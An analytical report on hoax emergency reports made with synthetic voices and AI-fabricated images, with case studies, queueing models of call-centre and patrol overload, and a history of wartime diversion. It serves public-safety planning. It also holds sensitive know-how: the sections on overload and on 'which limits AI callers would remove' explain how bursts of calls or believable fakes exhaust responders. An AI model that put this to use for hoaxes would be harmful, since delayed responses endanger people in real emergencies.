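Hoax callers were sending armed police to people's homes long before they could use synthetic voices. Tyler Barriss, whose false report led police in Wichita, Kansas, to shoot a man dead in December 2017, had privately bragged about dozens of swattings and bomb threats, KrebsOnSecurity (2018) found. In early 2023, while Torswats was selling synthetic calls, police in Kearney, Nebraska, warned of a separate series of calls from a man with what they took for a Middle Eastern accent, who claimed to be inside a school watching a shooting, according to Michigan Public (2023). Dispatchers send units to nearly every report of this kind, so a more convincing voice can do little to raise the success rate.

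The Michigan police departments dismissed Gores but might have believed a more convincing caller. However, nobody has published a count of failed calls for either synthetic or human voices, so the two can't be compared. The Torswats recordings don't provide that count, because the operator chose which ones to post. I expect synthetic voices to help hoax callers most where staff have grown suspicious of a particular voice or script.

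The evidence that AI has made hoaxes more common is largely opinion. James Turgal, a 22-year FBI veteran who now works for the security company Optiv, told Fox News that advances in AI had helped drive an increase in swatting. He may be right, but the timing of the increase doesn't show that AI contributed to it. NPR had already reported fake threats to 182 schools in 28 states by October 2022, according to Vice, and cheap internet calling spread over the same years.

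Filion's record suggests that the synthetic voice saved him little work. He made 375 calls over about 17 months, or about 22 a month, which anyone with a phone could manage. One person could also have managed his busiest spell, which Longreads describes, when he called police dozens of times in 24 hours and tried to threaten a school in every county of Washington state. Prices don't suggest that costs collapsed either. The Public Safety Threat Alliance's 2026 report puts the usual fee at $50 to $75, the same range that Torswats advertised three years earlier.

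Conversational systems could change this because they remove the need for a person on each call. A person who spends two minutes on each hoax can make at most 30 an hour, whereas software could hold 30 conversations at once. It is therefore reasonable to fear that hoax calls will become more frequent, though none of the cases above clearly involved such a system.

Synthetic voices have most plausibly helped hoax callers by making them harder to trace, but they are one of several methods and would not hide a caller for long if the phone could be traced. Axios' *School shooter hoaxes will only get worse, experts say* (2025) lists them alongside masked internet addresses and caller-ID spoofing, which makes a call show a number that isn't the caller's own. In the APCO survey, 549 respondents named spoofing as a barrier to checking a call and 466 named internet phone services, compared with 262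 who reported AI voices.

Filion's disguised voice worked on the phone, but his online pseudonyms gave him away. A private detective, Brad Dennis, traced them and passed his findings to the FBI, Longreads reports. Police arrested Filion in January 2024, eleven months after the Dubuque call. He had needed publicity to find customers, while Gores wanted to impress his peers and performed for an audience that included researchers. Someone staging a diversion hoax has no reason to advertise, so an artificial voice would protect them better, at least until the second crime exposed them to witnesses.

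## Fabricated images passed on by people who believe them

The hoax callers described so far lied to call-takers, who had some chance of detecting the lie. Checks on the caller find nothing wrong when someone reports a fabricated image they believe is real. That person calls from their own phone, gives the same answer if asked a question twice, and sounds frightened because they are.

### The intruder prank

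In autumn 2025, a prank spread on TikTok and other apps. People used an AI image tool to add a homeless man to a photo of their own home, sent the picture to a parent or partner with an alarming message, and posted the reaction online. Some recipients called the police.

The best-documented response was in Fountain, Colorado. KRDO's *Police warn against viral AI intruder prank* (2025) reports that a mother called 911 after her daughter texted that a strange man had walked into the house and asked to use the toilet. The daughter had sent a picture of him, and the mother then couldn't reach her. Police sent every available officer and detective. Nobody answered their knock, and they were preparing to force their way in when the daughter came to the door and admitted it was a prank. Particle.news' *Fountain Police Mobilize After AI ‘Homeless Man’ Prank Triggers False Burglary Call*, an automated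 digest and therefore a weaker source, puts the response at ten officers and several detectives. The response left the rest of Fountain without police cover, but no other calls came in at the time.

The mother's calls and the officers' knock went unanswered, which made the danger look more real. A daughter may ignore her phone because she is playing a joke, or be unable to reach it because an intruder has cornered her. The picture probably never reached the emergency communications centre. The mother described the man in words, so detection software and provenance tools, which record where an image came from, would have had nothing to examine.

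Public accounts of the other calls don't give the number of units sent. Officers in Round Rock, Texas, responded to two calls in one weekend, according to the City of Round Rock's *Viral social media trend causing misuse of emergency services*. In Poole, England, a parent's 999 call triggered an emergency response, Police1's *‘AI homeless man prank'* reported. Dorset Police said the hoax had used up "valuable deployable resources" and asked people to try to rule out a prank before dialling 999, according to PetaPixel's *‘AI Homeless Man’ Photo Trend on TikTok is Wasting Police Time*.

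Police in Yonkers, New York, said that officers were driving to calls prompted by the AI "homeless man" prank with lights and sirens, and turning back only when the family realised it was a joke (Najib, 2025, *Police departments issue warnings on AI 'homeless man' prank*). Irish police said the prank had led to emergency deployments "on a number of occasions", in a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database. *AI 'Homeless Man' Prank in China Triggers Police Response* (Zhu, 2025) reports that a woman in Anhui province sent her husband a fake intruder picture while he was out at dinner to test his reaction. He believed it, and an emergency response followed.

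It is unclear how many people tried the prank. Police1 reported more than 19.7 million TikTok posts for one search phrase, while Young, in *Police warn against pranking people with AI images of homeless intruder*, reported hundreds of videos under the prank's own hashtags. The larger number probably includes many posts that matched only some of the words.

John Burke, a police captain in Salem, Massachusetts, told Young that he saw the prank as "a new version of swatting". The danger at the house is similar, but most of these pranksters wanted to frighten a relative and didn't plan on the police coming. This difference in intent also makes the prank harder to prosecute. Fountain police brought no charges, because the mother had believed what she reported and the daughter hadn't called 911 herself.

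### Fire engines and search teams

On 4 September 2025 firefighters in Manila received a photo of a burning truck in the Parola district. Four fire engines from the national fire service and volunteer brigades responded, and the crews found the truck intact, according to GMA News' *Firefighters tricked by AI-generated photo of burning truck in Manila*. According to The Freeman's *Irresponsible use of AI* (2025), the person who passed the photo on said he too had thought it was real. Samuel Fenix, the chief of one volunteer brigade, pointed out that crews hurrying to a fire can hit something on the way. A false report therefore endangers people on the road as well as those waiting for help elsewhere.

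In Qinghai, China, a man used AI to fake a picture of himself in the Yellow River, hoping to frighten his wife into thinking he was attempting suicide, and police launched a full-scale search. The evidence for this case is thin. It comes from *Man Uses AI to Fake Suicide Photo, Triggers Emergency Response in Qinghai*, an entry in the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Software wrote the summary, which doesn't identify who called the police or how many people searched. A similar OECD entry, *Indian Teen Uses AI-Generated Images to Fake Kidnapping for Ransom* (2026), describes a schoolboy in Uttar Pradesh who faked pictures of his own injuries to get money from his father for gaming debts. Police mobilised and found him safe.

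The clearest case of a fake image diverting responders comes from the search for an escaped wolf in Daejeon, South Korea. Neukgu, a two-year-old male, dug his way out of a zoo there on 8 April 2026. A man in his 40s used AI to make a picture of the wolf trotting through a nearby road junction, and somebody reported it to the search authorities. The city then texted residents that the wolf had gone towards the junction. Teams searching the hills near the zoo moved to another district, according to Asia Business Daily's *"I Did It for Fun"... Man in His 40s Arrested*.

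City staff used the fake picture of the escaped wolf in briefings, and the fire department used it in announcements. The news agency AFP, whose report appears in The Peninsula's *S. Korea arrests man for spreading AI-generated image of escaped wolf* (2026), also distributed the picture and later withdrew it. A resident who saw the wolf at the junction on the news, in a text from the city and in a fire department notice might have counted these as three separate sources, although all three came from the same man.

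The authorities had sent hundreds of firefighters, police officers and soldiers to look for Neukgu. Police said the image delayed his capture by as many as nine days, but that can't be right, because he was only free for nine days and searchers would have had to catch him at once without it. AFP reported that he slipped away despite several sightings, which suggests he was hard to catch anyway. The image certainly cost the searchers time, but nobody has published a credible figure for how much.

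Police found the man by comparing the picture with security-camera footage from around the zoo and then checking his AI use and uploads. They arrested him for obstructing official duties by deception, and he reportedly said he did it for fun. If he had planned a crime in the hills that the search teams left, the picture would have been a diversion hoax.

### The bridge at Lancaster

After a magnitude 3.3 earthquake shook parts of north-west England on the night of 3 December 2025, a fabricated picture that appeared to show major damage to a railway bridge in Lancaster spread on social media. Network Rail, which runs Britain's tracks, halted trains over the bridge for about an hour and a half while staff inspected it. The bridge was sound, but the stoppage delayed 32 passenger and freight services, according to 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI-manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025).

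The rail minister, Hendy (2025), told Parliament in *Railways* that Network Rail had treated the image like an unconfirmed call from a member of the public. In such cases its staff slow or stop trains and send someone to look, while checking with drivers, cameras and sensors on the structure. Acting before the report is confirmed is sensible, because a train on a broken bridge would do far more harm than 32 late services, but it also means that an unverified picture can close a line. The earthquake probably made the image more believable, since it gave people a reason to expect damage that night.

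It is less certain that AI made the picture than many accounts suggest. The minister called it AI-generated, and so does the OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Bridge Collapse Image Disrupts UK Rail Services* (2025). But two weeks after the incident, the law firm CMS wrote in *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025) that nobody had verified where the image came from and that AI was only suspected. No formal investigation had begun. Someone with more skill and time could have made the same picture in an older editing program, and Network Rail would presumably have reacted the same way.

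### Cloned voices of relatives

People also report fake kidnapping calls that they believe are real, though the fabrication is a voice instead of a picture. The City of Lawrence's *AI Voice Cloning Scams Hit Lawrence* (2025) gives a fuller account of the Kansas case, in which a woman reported that her mother was a hostage, and places it in September 2025, not November. Arriving officers learned that the woman's brother had received the same call and that the mother wasn't answering her phone.

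Officers were preparing to surround the mother's workplace when her phone began to move. They then spotted a car with a man and a woman inside and made a high-risk stop, which American police use when they think the people in a car may be armed. In such a stop, officers draw their weapons, order the occupants out, make them walk backwards with their hands in view and handcuff them. Both people complied. The woman, apparently the mother herself, was giving a man she knew a lift to pick up his car.

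Other accurate details besides the phone's location also fitted the false story. The brother and sister had both heard the story from the same scammers, so he seemed to be a second witness. The two people in the car looked like a hostage and her captor. If either of them had panicked or reached for something, officers might have shot an innocent person.

On 17 July 2026 a resident of Boone County, Missouri, received a similar call. The phone showed their daughter's name and number, and a voice like hers said that someone had kidnapped her at gunpoint. A second voice demanded a ransom. Police found the daughter safe in Jefferson City, unaware of the call, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1615*. The sheriff's office titled its public notice "Swatting Incident Information", but the callers wanted money and gained nothing from a police response.

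Neither account explains how the police knew that a voice was synthetic. The background voice in the Lawrence case could have been an accomplice's, as in the older version of the scam. Jake Becchina, a spokesman for the Kansas City police, told Axios that any of these scams could be using AI but that no victim had reported knowing that AI was used. Both cases are good evidence that an honest caller can send armed police after an innocent person, but weaker evidence that AI was necessary.

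### When the person with the fake reports it

On 24 March 2026, a man in a shop in Lake Mary, Florida, told a sheriff's deputy that people were getting into his patrol car outside and showed him a video, about three seconds long, of two figures entering it. The deputy went to look and found nothing disturbed. Store camera footage showed that nobody had approached the car, and detectives concluded that the video was fabricated, probably with AI, according to the Seminole County Sheriff's Office's *Lake Worth Man Arrested After Using AI-Generated Deepfake Video* (2026).

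This was a direct false report, so ordinary police work dealt with it quickly. The man had met the deputy in person and posted about the encounter on his own social media accounts. Detectives had a warrant within three days, and he was arrested in Puerto Rico on 8 April. He faces two felony and two misdemeanour charges, including fabricating evidence and making a false report of a crime.

WFTV reported at least two cases in which people showed officers fake videos of crimes. The trick took up one deputy for a short time, but it wasn't harmless. In a popular TikTok clip that WFTV described, a Seminole County deputy has his hand on his holster.

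A reported school fire in Johannesburg may belong with the Florida case. On 5 January 2026 a picture circulated of Orlando West High School in Soweto in flames. The city's emergency services visited the school and found no fire, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1605* (2026), which doesn't give the number of vehicles sent. One of the news reports it collects says a youngster allegedly sent the picture to the emergency services directly. If he knew it was fake, he was lying to them, and they could have questioned him about it. If he had found the picture online and believed it, this would be a relayed report like the one in Manila, but the emergency services would have received the same message.

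### A fake during a real alarm

The fire alarm at Bellaire High School in Texas went off shortly after 9 a.m., and staff evacuated the building. Crews from the Houston and Bellaire fire departments found no flames, only a little smoke near some lockers, which they traced to a leak of freon, a refrigerant gas. While the crews were there, someone posted an AI-generated picture of fire coming through the roof. The picture didn't cause the fire response, but worried parents began calling the police and the school district, as PetaPixel's *AI Photo of a Fire Sparks Panic at High School* reported.

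The image added calls to an incident that was already under way. PetaPixel reports only that police received "multiple" calls, and does not indicate that anyone else had to wait. In the Bellaire case, there was also a risk that people who recognized the picture as fake would wrongly conclude that nothing was happening at the school.

The cases differ in whether the same units would have gone out without the fabrication. In Manila, the photo seems to have been the whole report, so no engine would have left without it. In Daejeon, the search was already running, and the picture changed where people looked. Fountain and Qinghai are less clear. In Fountain, a text about a strange man, followed by silence, might have brought the police without any picture, and in Qinghai, a written suicide threat could also have started a search. AI made the lie more convincing in both cases, but nobody can say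 whether that was decisive.

### What incident databases and police logs can show

Two public databases collect many of these events. Editors at the AI Incident Database group news reports under numbered incidents, while the OECD's monitor uses software to summarise and label articles. Both databases are useful for finding cases and for establishing that a kind of event has happened. Together with the press reports, they show that people in at least eight countries have sent responders to emergencies that were invented or distorted using fabricated media, probably made with AI.

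The OECD's incident entries can't show how often fabricated images lead to emergency calls. *AI-Generated 'Homeless Man' Prank on TikTok Triggers Emergency Calls* is a single entry covering the United States and Britain, although police in Salem, Round Rock and Poole alone dealt with six separate incidents, so counting entries would give too few emergencies. The entry for the Irish cases, *AI-Generated Home Intruder Prank Causes Emergency Service Disruption in Ireland*, draws on about 17 news articles, most of which repeat the same police warning, so counting articles would reflect press interest.

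The labels are unreliable too. The OECD's software classed the BBC's story about the Poole prank as an "incident" (harm had occurred), Yahoo's as a "hazard" (harm was only plausible), and some Bosnian reports as neither. Dates can also mislead. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1197* places the Manila fire on 26 April 2025, although one of the articles it links gives 4 September. The database added its Johannesburg entry in July 2026, more than six months after the event. Such delays make the most recent months look quieter than they were.

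Police logs should be a better source than news reports, since they include calls that never made the news. The Police Service of Northern Ireland searched its call-handling system for "AI" and found 48 entries in 2024 and 63 in 2025, a rise of 31%, according to PSNI's *Generative AI* (2026). The service also listed the subject of each 2025 entry. About a third concerned sexual deepfakes or sexual blackmail. Thirteen were mental-health calls, four of them on 6 and 7 December and possibly from one person. Two people reported phone threats made with an AI voice. None of the 63 entries describes a fake intruder or any other false emergency.

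Hoax calls to the same police service rose from 2,666 a year to more than 4,400 between 2020 and 2023 (Moore, 2024, *Ambulance Service wasting 74 days a year answering hoax calls*). Even if all 63 AI entries had been hoaxes, they would amount to about 1.4% of the later figure. But the search could find only entries in which staff had typed "AI". If a parent believes a fabricated picture is real and reports an intruder, staff will log a burglary unless someone later adds the explanation. The count is therefore not a reliable upper limit on relayed reports.

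Crime records are no easier to search. When someone asked the same police service how many crimes since 2023 had involved AI, it refused because its system has no field for that. Staff would have to read all 267,000 recorded crimes, which would take about 22,000 hours, according to PSNI's *Incidents Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025). At the £25 an hour that the law allows, the search would cost £550,000, and the police can refuse any request that would cost more than £450.

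## Overloading call centres and response units

Anyone who knows a centre's staffing can calculate how extra calls would affect it, even though police records can't show how many fabricated reports come in. Call-takers run out when too many people ring at once, and field units (police cars, ambulances and fire engines) run out when dispatchers have already sent them elsewhere. Either shortage can happen alone. Hundreds of silent calls could block the phones while patrol cars remained available, and a few believable reports of gunmen could occupy all of a town's police without overloading the call-takers.

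If a call-taker dismisses a report, it takes up only the time on the phone, but if the call-taker believes it, it also takes up a response unit for much longer. Martinez Jordan and Stiber (2024), in *Graph-based Modeling and Simulation of Emergency Services Communication Systems*, simulated the emergency communications centre that serves Seattle's police, using a month of records in which 41,217 calls lasted an average of 204 seconds. They assumed that field units spent an average of 20 minutes at the scene, plus the drive there. At those figures, an ordinary report occupies a unit for at least six times as long as it occupies a call-taker. A report of a school shooting occupies many units for an hour or more.

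### Why waiting times jump

Call centres commonly estimate waiting times with the Erlang C formula, which grew out of the Danish engineer Agner Krarup Erlang's work on telephone exchanges about a century ago. The version below follows *Introduction to Queueing Theory and Stochastic Teletraffic Models* (2013). It needs the number of call-takers (k), the number of calls arriving each hour (λ) and the number of calls one call-taker can finish in an hour (μ). Dividing λ by μ gives the load, A, which is the average number of call-takers at work at any moment. The chance C that a new caller finds everyone busy is

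C = T ÷ (1 + A + A²/2! + … + Aᵏ⁻¹/(k−1)! + T), where T = (Aᵏ/k!) × k/(k − A)

and the mean wait is

W = C ÷ (kμ − λ).

The exclamation mark means multiplying a number by every positive whole number below it, so 4! is 24. The denominator of the last fraction is the centre's spare capacity, the number of extra calls its staff could finish in an hour.

A centre with ten call-takers and three-minute calls can handle 200 calls an hour, or 20 per call-taker. If 150 calls arrive in an hour, the load is 150 ÷ 20, or 7.5. T is then about 621 and the other terms add up to about 1,404, so C is 621 ÷ 2,025, or 0.307. Dividing C by the spare capacity of 50 calls an hour gives an average wait of 0.00613 hours, or 22 seconds. The other rows are calculated the same way.

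| Calls an hour | Call-takers | Share of time busy | Chance of having to wait | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 50% | 4% | 1 second |
| 150 | 10 | 75% | 31% | 22 seconds |
| 180 | 10 | 90% | 67% | 120 seconds |
| 195 | 10 | 97.5% | 91% | 11 minutes |
| 180 | 12 | 75% | 27% | 16 seconds |

A 20% rise in calls, from 150 to 180 an hour, makes the mean wait more than five times as long because the chance of finding everyone busy roughly doubles and the spare capacity that clears the queue falls from 50 calls an hour to 20. At 195 calls an hour, the mean wait reaches 11 minutes. At 200 or more, there is no stable average, and the queue grows until calls slow down or callers give up. Two extra call-takers help so much at 180 calls an hour because they triple the spare capacity.

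The average wait also obscures how long some callers wait. At 150 calls an hour, about one caller in four would wait longer than 15 seconds, so even without hoax calls this centre would miss the American standard of answering 90% of calls within that time.

### What the formula leaves out

Erlang C assumes that calls arrive independently at a steady average rate, that call lengths follow an exponential distribution (many short calls and a few long ones), that any free call-taker can take the next call, and that nobody hangs up while waiting. It calculates long-run averages, so it describes a busy afternoon better than a sudden burst of calls.

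The formula overstates waits because it ignores callers who hang up. In Martinez Jordan and Stiber's simulations, raising the rate from 45.6 to 84.2 calls an hour lengthened the mean wait only from 6.8 to 9.4 seconds, but the share of callers who gave up rose from 9% to 27.3%. A manager who tracked only waiting times would miss the overload.

Many of those callers try again. Martinez Jordan and Stiber use a figure from NENA, the US emergency-number association, that 85% of people who get a busy signal redial immediately. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a study of phone lines for the American food-aid programme SNAP, found that a standard model in which people who hang up never call back underestimates the staff needed. Each failed call is therefore likely to lead to another, which adds to the overload.

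Emergency calls also come in bunches, since one crash or fire can prompt dozens. Seattle's centre averaged 57 calls an hour in the month studied, but received 137 in its busiest hour. Martinez Jordan and Stiber estimate that six call-takers would keep waits to about ten seconds at the average rate. Those six could finish only about 106 calls an hour, so they would fall behind in the busiest hour even without a hoax.

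Simple arithmetic works better than Erlang C for a sudden burst of calls. In the earlier hypothetical case, 150 people rang about a fabricated picture of a burning tower block. At three minutes each, those calls would occupy ten call-takers for 45 minutes, even if nobody else rang. If the call-takers recognised the duplicates and ended each call after 30 seconds, the calls would take seven and a half minutes, and software that sorts duplicate calls could reduce that further.

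Large centres cope better with ordinary variation in calls. If the ten call-takers in the example each had a separate queue and 15 calls an hour, the mean wait would be nine minutes instead of 22 seconds, because one call-taker could sit idle while people queued for another. *Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems* (Van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart, 2017) explains this effect and a staffing rule that follows from it, which is that spare staff should grow with the square root of the load. Under one version of the rule, a centre with a load of 9 needs three spare call-takers, or 12 in all, and a centre with a load of 100 needs ten, or 110 in all.

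The larger centre uses its staff more efficiently, running at 91% of capacity against the smaller centre's 75%. But a 10% surge would fill it, whereas the smaller centre could take a third more calls. The larger centre is still harder to overload, since filling it takes ten more simultaneous calls instead of three. The rule suits random variation, and a deliberate surge can be much bigger.

### How field units run out

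Unlike with call-takers, the location of patrol cars matters. The standard way to model this is the hypercube model, which the operations researcher Richard Larson published in 1974. *A Geometrically Convergent Solution to Spatial Hypercube Queueing Models* (Hua, Luo and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Each unit is either free or busy at any moment, so three units have eight possible combinations, which can be drawn as the corners of a cube. Each additional unit adds a dimension to the figure.

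The modeller divides the area into small zones and assigns each one a share of the calls and a list of units in order of preference, usually starting with the nearest. When a call comes in, the first free unit on the zone's list responds. If every unit is busy, the call waits. The model then calculates how often each combination of free and busy units occurs over the long run, and uses this to work out how busy each unit is and how long people in each zone wait.

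Unlike a call centre, a police force slows down well before it runs out of cars. When a car leaves on a false report, the next call in its zone goes to a car further away. Response times rise sharply once no cars are left.

Suppose the town with ten patrol cars from the start of this account has four of them busy on average, on jobs of half an hour each. If distance didn't matter, the Erlang C formula would give a chance of about 0.9% of finding every car busy and a mean wait for a car of under three seconds. Sending five cars to search a school leaves five to handle the same number of other calls, which raises the chance of finding them all busy to 55% and the mean wait to about 17 minutes. Those are long-run figures, and the queue would not build up fully during an hour-long search, but waits would still rise.

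Planners have used the hypercube model to deploy police cars in Rotterdam and New Haven, Connecticut, and ambulances in several places, according to Hua and colleagues. The model has limits for studying hoaxes, partly because its basic version assigns only one unit to each call, although later versions allow for several. *Generalized Hypercube Queueing Models with Overlapping Service Regions* (2023) found that Larson's version does not capture what happens under high workloads, when an overloaded service would most need it. The model also leaves out call-taking, as Xue and Roy (2021) point out in *Cyber-Physical Queueing-Network Model for Risk Management*. Studying a hoax wave that strains call-takers and patrol cars together requires a model of both.

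### What a delay costs

The best evidence that delay harms people comes from cardiac arrest, when the heart stops pumping blood. Goto, Funada and Goto (2018), in *Relationship Between Emergency Medical Services Response Time and Bystander Intervention*, analysed 553,426 out-of-hospital cases in a Japanese registry from 2010 to 2014. Each extra minute before the ambulance arrived was associated with 11% lower odds of surviving one month without serious brain damage, which compounds to about 44% lower odds over five minutes. The relationship varied with whether bystanders tried to help.

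*Influence of advanced life support response time on out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*, a smaller study of 4,278 adults in Taipei, similarly found that each minute's delay in the arrival of advanced care reduced the chance of leaving hospital alive by 7%. Sund (2013), in *Developing an analytical tool for evaluating EMS system design changes*, combined simulated driving times around Stockholm with survival records. His model predicted that 3.9% of patients would survive, or 4.6% if ambulances arrived a minute sooner.

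Researchers can't delay ambulances at random, so all this evidence comes from comparing patients who also differed in other ways. A patient far from an ambulance station may also be far from anyone who knows how to help. *Longer collapse-to-first-medical-contact interval is independently associated with ROSC in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* found that patients who waited longer for medical help were more likely to have their heartbeat return, and its title suggests that differences between the patients may explain this. The paper acknowledges that in large registries in Japan, Korea and Sweden, each extra minute of waiting was associated with 10% to 15% lower odds of a good outcome.

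These figures allow a rough estimate of the harm in the call-centre example, where the wait rises from 22 to 120 seconds and callers lose about 1.6 minutes. If a minute on hold does as much damage as a minute on the road, the odds of survival would be 17% lower, based on the Japanese figure. With Stockholm's survival rate of 3.9% as the baseline, survivors would fall from 39 to about 32 in every 1,000 cardiac arrests.

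Cardiac arrests are rare in any one hour, though. At the rates in the paper on heartbeat return, a city of a million people has 500 to 900 a year, or about one every ten to 17 hours. An hour of such waits would therefore cause, on average, less than a thousandth of an extra death from cardiac arrest. Strokes, fires, attacks and longer delays would add to the total. A search that ties up ambulances for an hour is worse than a slow phone line because it can delay help by many minutes.

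The evidence on violence is thinner. Martinez Jordan and Stiber cite a 2016 paper by Stratmann and Thomas that linked faster 911 responses to significantly lower homicide rates. Quick help can plausibly stop an assault from becoming a killing, but cities where police respond quickly may have fewer killings for other reasons.

### A flood that nobody may have intended

In October 2016 an 18-year-old in Arizona posted a link on Twitter that made some iPhones dial 911 repeatedly. According to the BBC's *Teen hacker 'accidentally' causes 911 attack*, he told police he had meant to share different code that only froze phones, hoping Apple would pay him for finding the flaw. Morris (2016) reported in *iOS Flaw Fuels Teen's Accidental Attack on 911 Emergency Systems* that people clicked the link 1,849 times and that one centre received more than 100 hang-up calls within minutes.

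*Teen Sentenced After 911 Call System Computer Tampering*, from the Arizona Attorney General's Office, reports more than 300 hang-up calls to four agencies between 24 and 26 October, far fewer than the thousands of bogus calls the BBC reported. The office called the attack reckless and said the calls could have shut down 911 across Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix, but it didn't say that they had. The teenager pleaded guilty to one count of computer tampering and received three years' probation.

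The 300 calls were dangerous because they came in bunches. Spread evenly over three days, they would have been about four an hour, which any large centre could absorb. They also came from ordinary people's phones, so the centres had no single number to block. Mirsky and Guri have simulated a deliberate attack using infected mobile phones, which, according to Martinez Jordan and Stiber's summary, could disrupt emergency services across a whole state for long periods.

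### Waves of hoaxes

The school hoaxes of 2022 show how many schools and emergency services one persistent caller can reach. In *Those fake active shooter calls to schools?*, NPR analysed the records of an internet phone number used to make a false bomb report about a Louisiana high school. Over 40 days that spring, the number made or received 437 calls, all on ten days. It reached 125 places in 19 states, nearly all of them schools, police, fire departments or emergency dispatchers. On 21 April alone, it reached 80 places in Louisiana, Arizona and New Mexico.

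Those numbers are small for a phone network. About 350 of the calls were outgoing. On the three busiest days the caller was active for six to eight hours, averaging roughly 11 to 15 calls an hour spread over many towns. That rate would not make any centre's phones fail. The burden fell on field units, since each call that was believed could set off a search.

Such a search can occupy a whole area's emergency services. At 9:47 a.m. on 22 February 2023, a caller reported a shooting at a high school in Twin Falls, Idaho. Police, sheriff's deputies, firefighters, tactical teams, ambulances and helicopters responded, according to NPR's *What could make a hoax call reporting a school shooting worse?*. Officers searched the building three times, and it was nearly 11 a.m. before the lieutenant in charge felt confident that there was no gunman.

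Hoaxers in that period often called schools across one state within minutes of each other. This weakens mutual aid, because a neighbouring force that would normally lend cars may be searching a school in its own area. Something similar may have happened in October 2026, when four Wisconsin school districts reported threats or related disruptions on the same day, according to International Business Times UK's *Four Wisconsin School Districts Face Same-Day Threats* (2026). Authorities classed the incidents in two of the districts as swatting.

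A warning about hoax calls doesn't necessarily keep units from being diverted, because officers may still have to search the scene. In September 2022 a caller told police in Chillicothe, Ohio, that a gunman had injured 24 students. After officers had run through the school with guns drawn and found nothing, one asked the others whether they had seen that day's email about swatting.

Zoos became a frequent target of threats in 2026. Como Park Zoo in St Paul, Minnesota, evacuated over a bomb threat on 6 June and stayed closed for the rest of the day after a search found nothing (Longworth, *Bomb threat forces evacuation at Como Park Zoo in St. Paul*, 2026). Two days later, a hoax made hundreds of people shelter in place at the San Francisco Zoo (ABC7 San Francisco, *'Swatting' hoax threat prompts temporary lockdown at San Francisco Zoo*, 2026). On 6 July, a report of several explosive devices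 forced a Texas zoo to evacuate, and the headline of San Angelo LIVE!'s *Abilene Zoo Evacuated After Another Bomb Threat* (2026) indicates that it wasn't the first such threat.

The Akron Zoo in Ohio closed because of a threat on a Saturday later that month, Maczko (2026) reported in *Akron Zoo back open after bomb threat*. Turtle Back Zoo in New Jersey evacuated on 24 October, according to News 12 New Jersey's *Essex County Turtle Back Zoo evacuated after bomb threat* (2026). About 1,200 people had to leave the North Carolina Zoo on 5 November, and searchers found no bomb or armed person, Pelkey (2026) reported in *NC Zoo Evacuated, Searched After Bomb Threat, Reopens Friday*.

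These six incidents greatly affected the zoos but would not have overloaded the country's emergency services. They happened in six states over five months, so each local force had one large site to search and could ask neighbouring forces for help. Purgatory's university hoaxes, at least ten in five days, were also scattered across the country. Overload depends on how many hoaxes occur in the same area within an hour or two, so a national count is a poor measure of it.

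### Which limits AI callers would remove

A human hoaxer occupies at most one call-taker at a time. In the ten-person centre with 150 calls an hour, losing one call-taker for the whole day would lengthen the mean wait from 22 to about 61 seconds, but the centre would still work. Conversational software would let one hoaxer occupy several call-takers at once. It can also give each call a different voice, making it harder for staff to notice that the calls share a source.

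AI callers would still need access to the phone network. TextNow, the company behind the 2022 number, closed the accounts linked to the hoaxes and later blocked all use from Ethiopia, where the caller's internet connection appeared to be. NPR found that the hoax calls continued in 2023, so these measures slow callers but don't fully stop them. But a phone company can look for hundreds of calls to police and schools from a few new accounts without listening to any of the calls.

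Call routing also helps protect real emergency callers. 911 calls go to the centre that covers the caller's location, and NPR found that the school hoaxers typically rang a police department's non-emergency line instead. A centre can answer its 911 lines first, but this helps less where the same few people answer both lines and are already on the phone to a hoaxer.

Dispatchers send field units only if they believe a report or dare not ignore it, and a high volume of calls doesn't by itself make reports believable. In March 2023, staff at the 911 centre for Hastings, Nebraska, were immediately suspicious of a call because the teacher and room number the caller gave didn't exist. Twenty reports of gunmen in one small town on one morning would make staff doubt all of them, including any that were true. A flood of AI calls is therefore more likely to overwhelm call-takers than to tie up patrol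 cars.

Fabricated pictures get around more of these limits than AI callers do. If local people believe a picture of a burning building, they call from their own phones, the network routes them to the right centre, and no phone company notices anything unusual. The 2016 link worked similarly, through the phones of people who meant no harm. The number of calls depends on how many people nearby see and believe the picture before someone checks the building.

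## Diversion in war and by states

Armies have put far more effort than any hoaxer into sending an opponent's units to the wrong place, and historians can sometimes check the result against the opponent's records. According to *Deception*, a paper by Davis and Grabo from a 1972 seminar for the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, the American deception scholar Barton Whaley identified five things an attacker can mislead an enemy about: whether an attack is coming, when, where, how strong it will be and what form it will take. A diversion mainly misleads the enemy about where the attack will come.

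### Operation Fortitude, 1944

The Allies landed almost 133,000 soldiers in Normandy on 6 June 1944, according to English Heritage's *D-Day Deception*. They had 37 divisions for the campaign and faced about 60 German ones, so the Germans could have driven them back into the sea by quickly concentrating forces against the beaches. Operation Fortitude aimed to prevent that. Its southern half was meant to persuade the German high command that the main landing would come in the Pas-de-Calais, across from Dover, while its northern half feigned a threat to Norway.

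German commanders already tended to expect the Allied invasion at Calais. It offered the shortest sea crossing and the quickest route into Germany, and Field Marshal Erwin Rommel had heavily fortified the coast there.

The first version of the plan concentrated on hiding the Normandy preparations. Colonel David Strangeways, who ran deception for the British commander Bernard Montgomery, tore up a copy at a meeting in February 1944 and wrote his own. He had learned in North Africa that a deception has to make the enemy do something, not just think something. So he built up a threat to Calais that the Germans would have to guard against even after the landings had started.

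Strangeways's threat was the First United States Army Group, which existed only as an administrative shell but whose name the Germans had picked up from radio intercepts. He assigned it real and invented units and had George Patton, a general the Germans respected, lead it. After D-Day, the story was that Normandy was a distraction and that Patton's army was waiting to cross once the defenders left Calais.

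Most of the deception reached the Germans through fake radio traffic and double agents. Dummy tanks, though prominent in popular accounts, contributed little because German reconnaissance aircraft could no longer fly over England to see them. Wind and rain overturned many of the dummy landing craft, which were made of wood and canvas. The most successful agent was Juan Pujol García, a Spaniard code-named Garbo, who had a network of 27 fictional agents. The agents reported uniform badges and vehicle markings rather than announcing an invasion of Calais, and German analysts pieced together the false army from these details.

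Three days after the landings, Garbo told the Germans that Normandy was a diversion. They kept around 20 divisions near Calais for about seven weeks, into late July, while the Allies built up their strength in Normandy.

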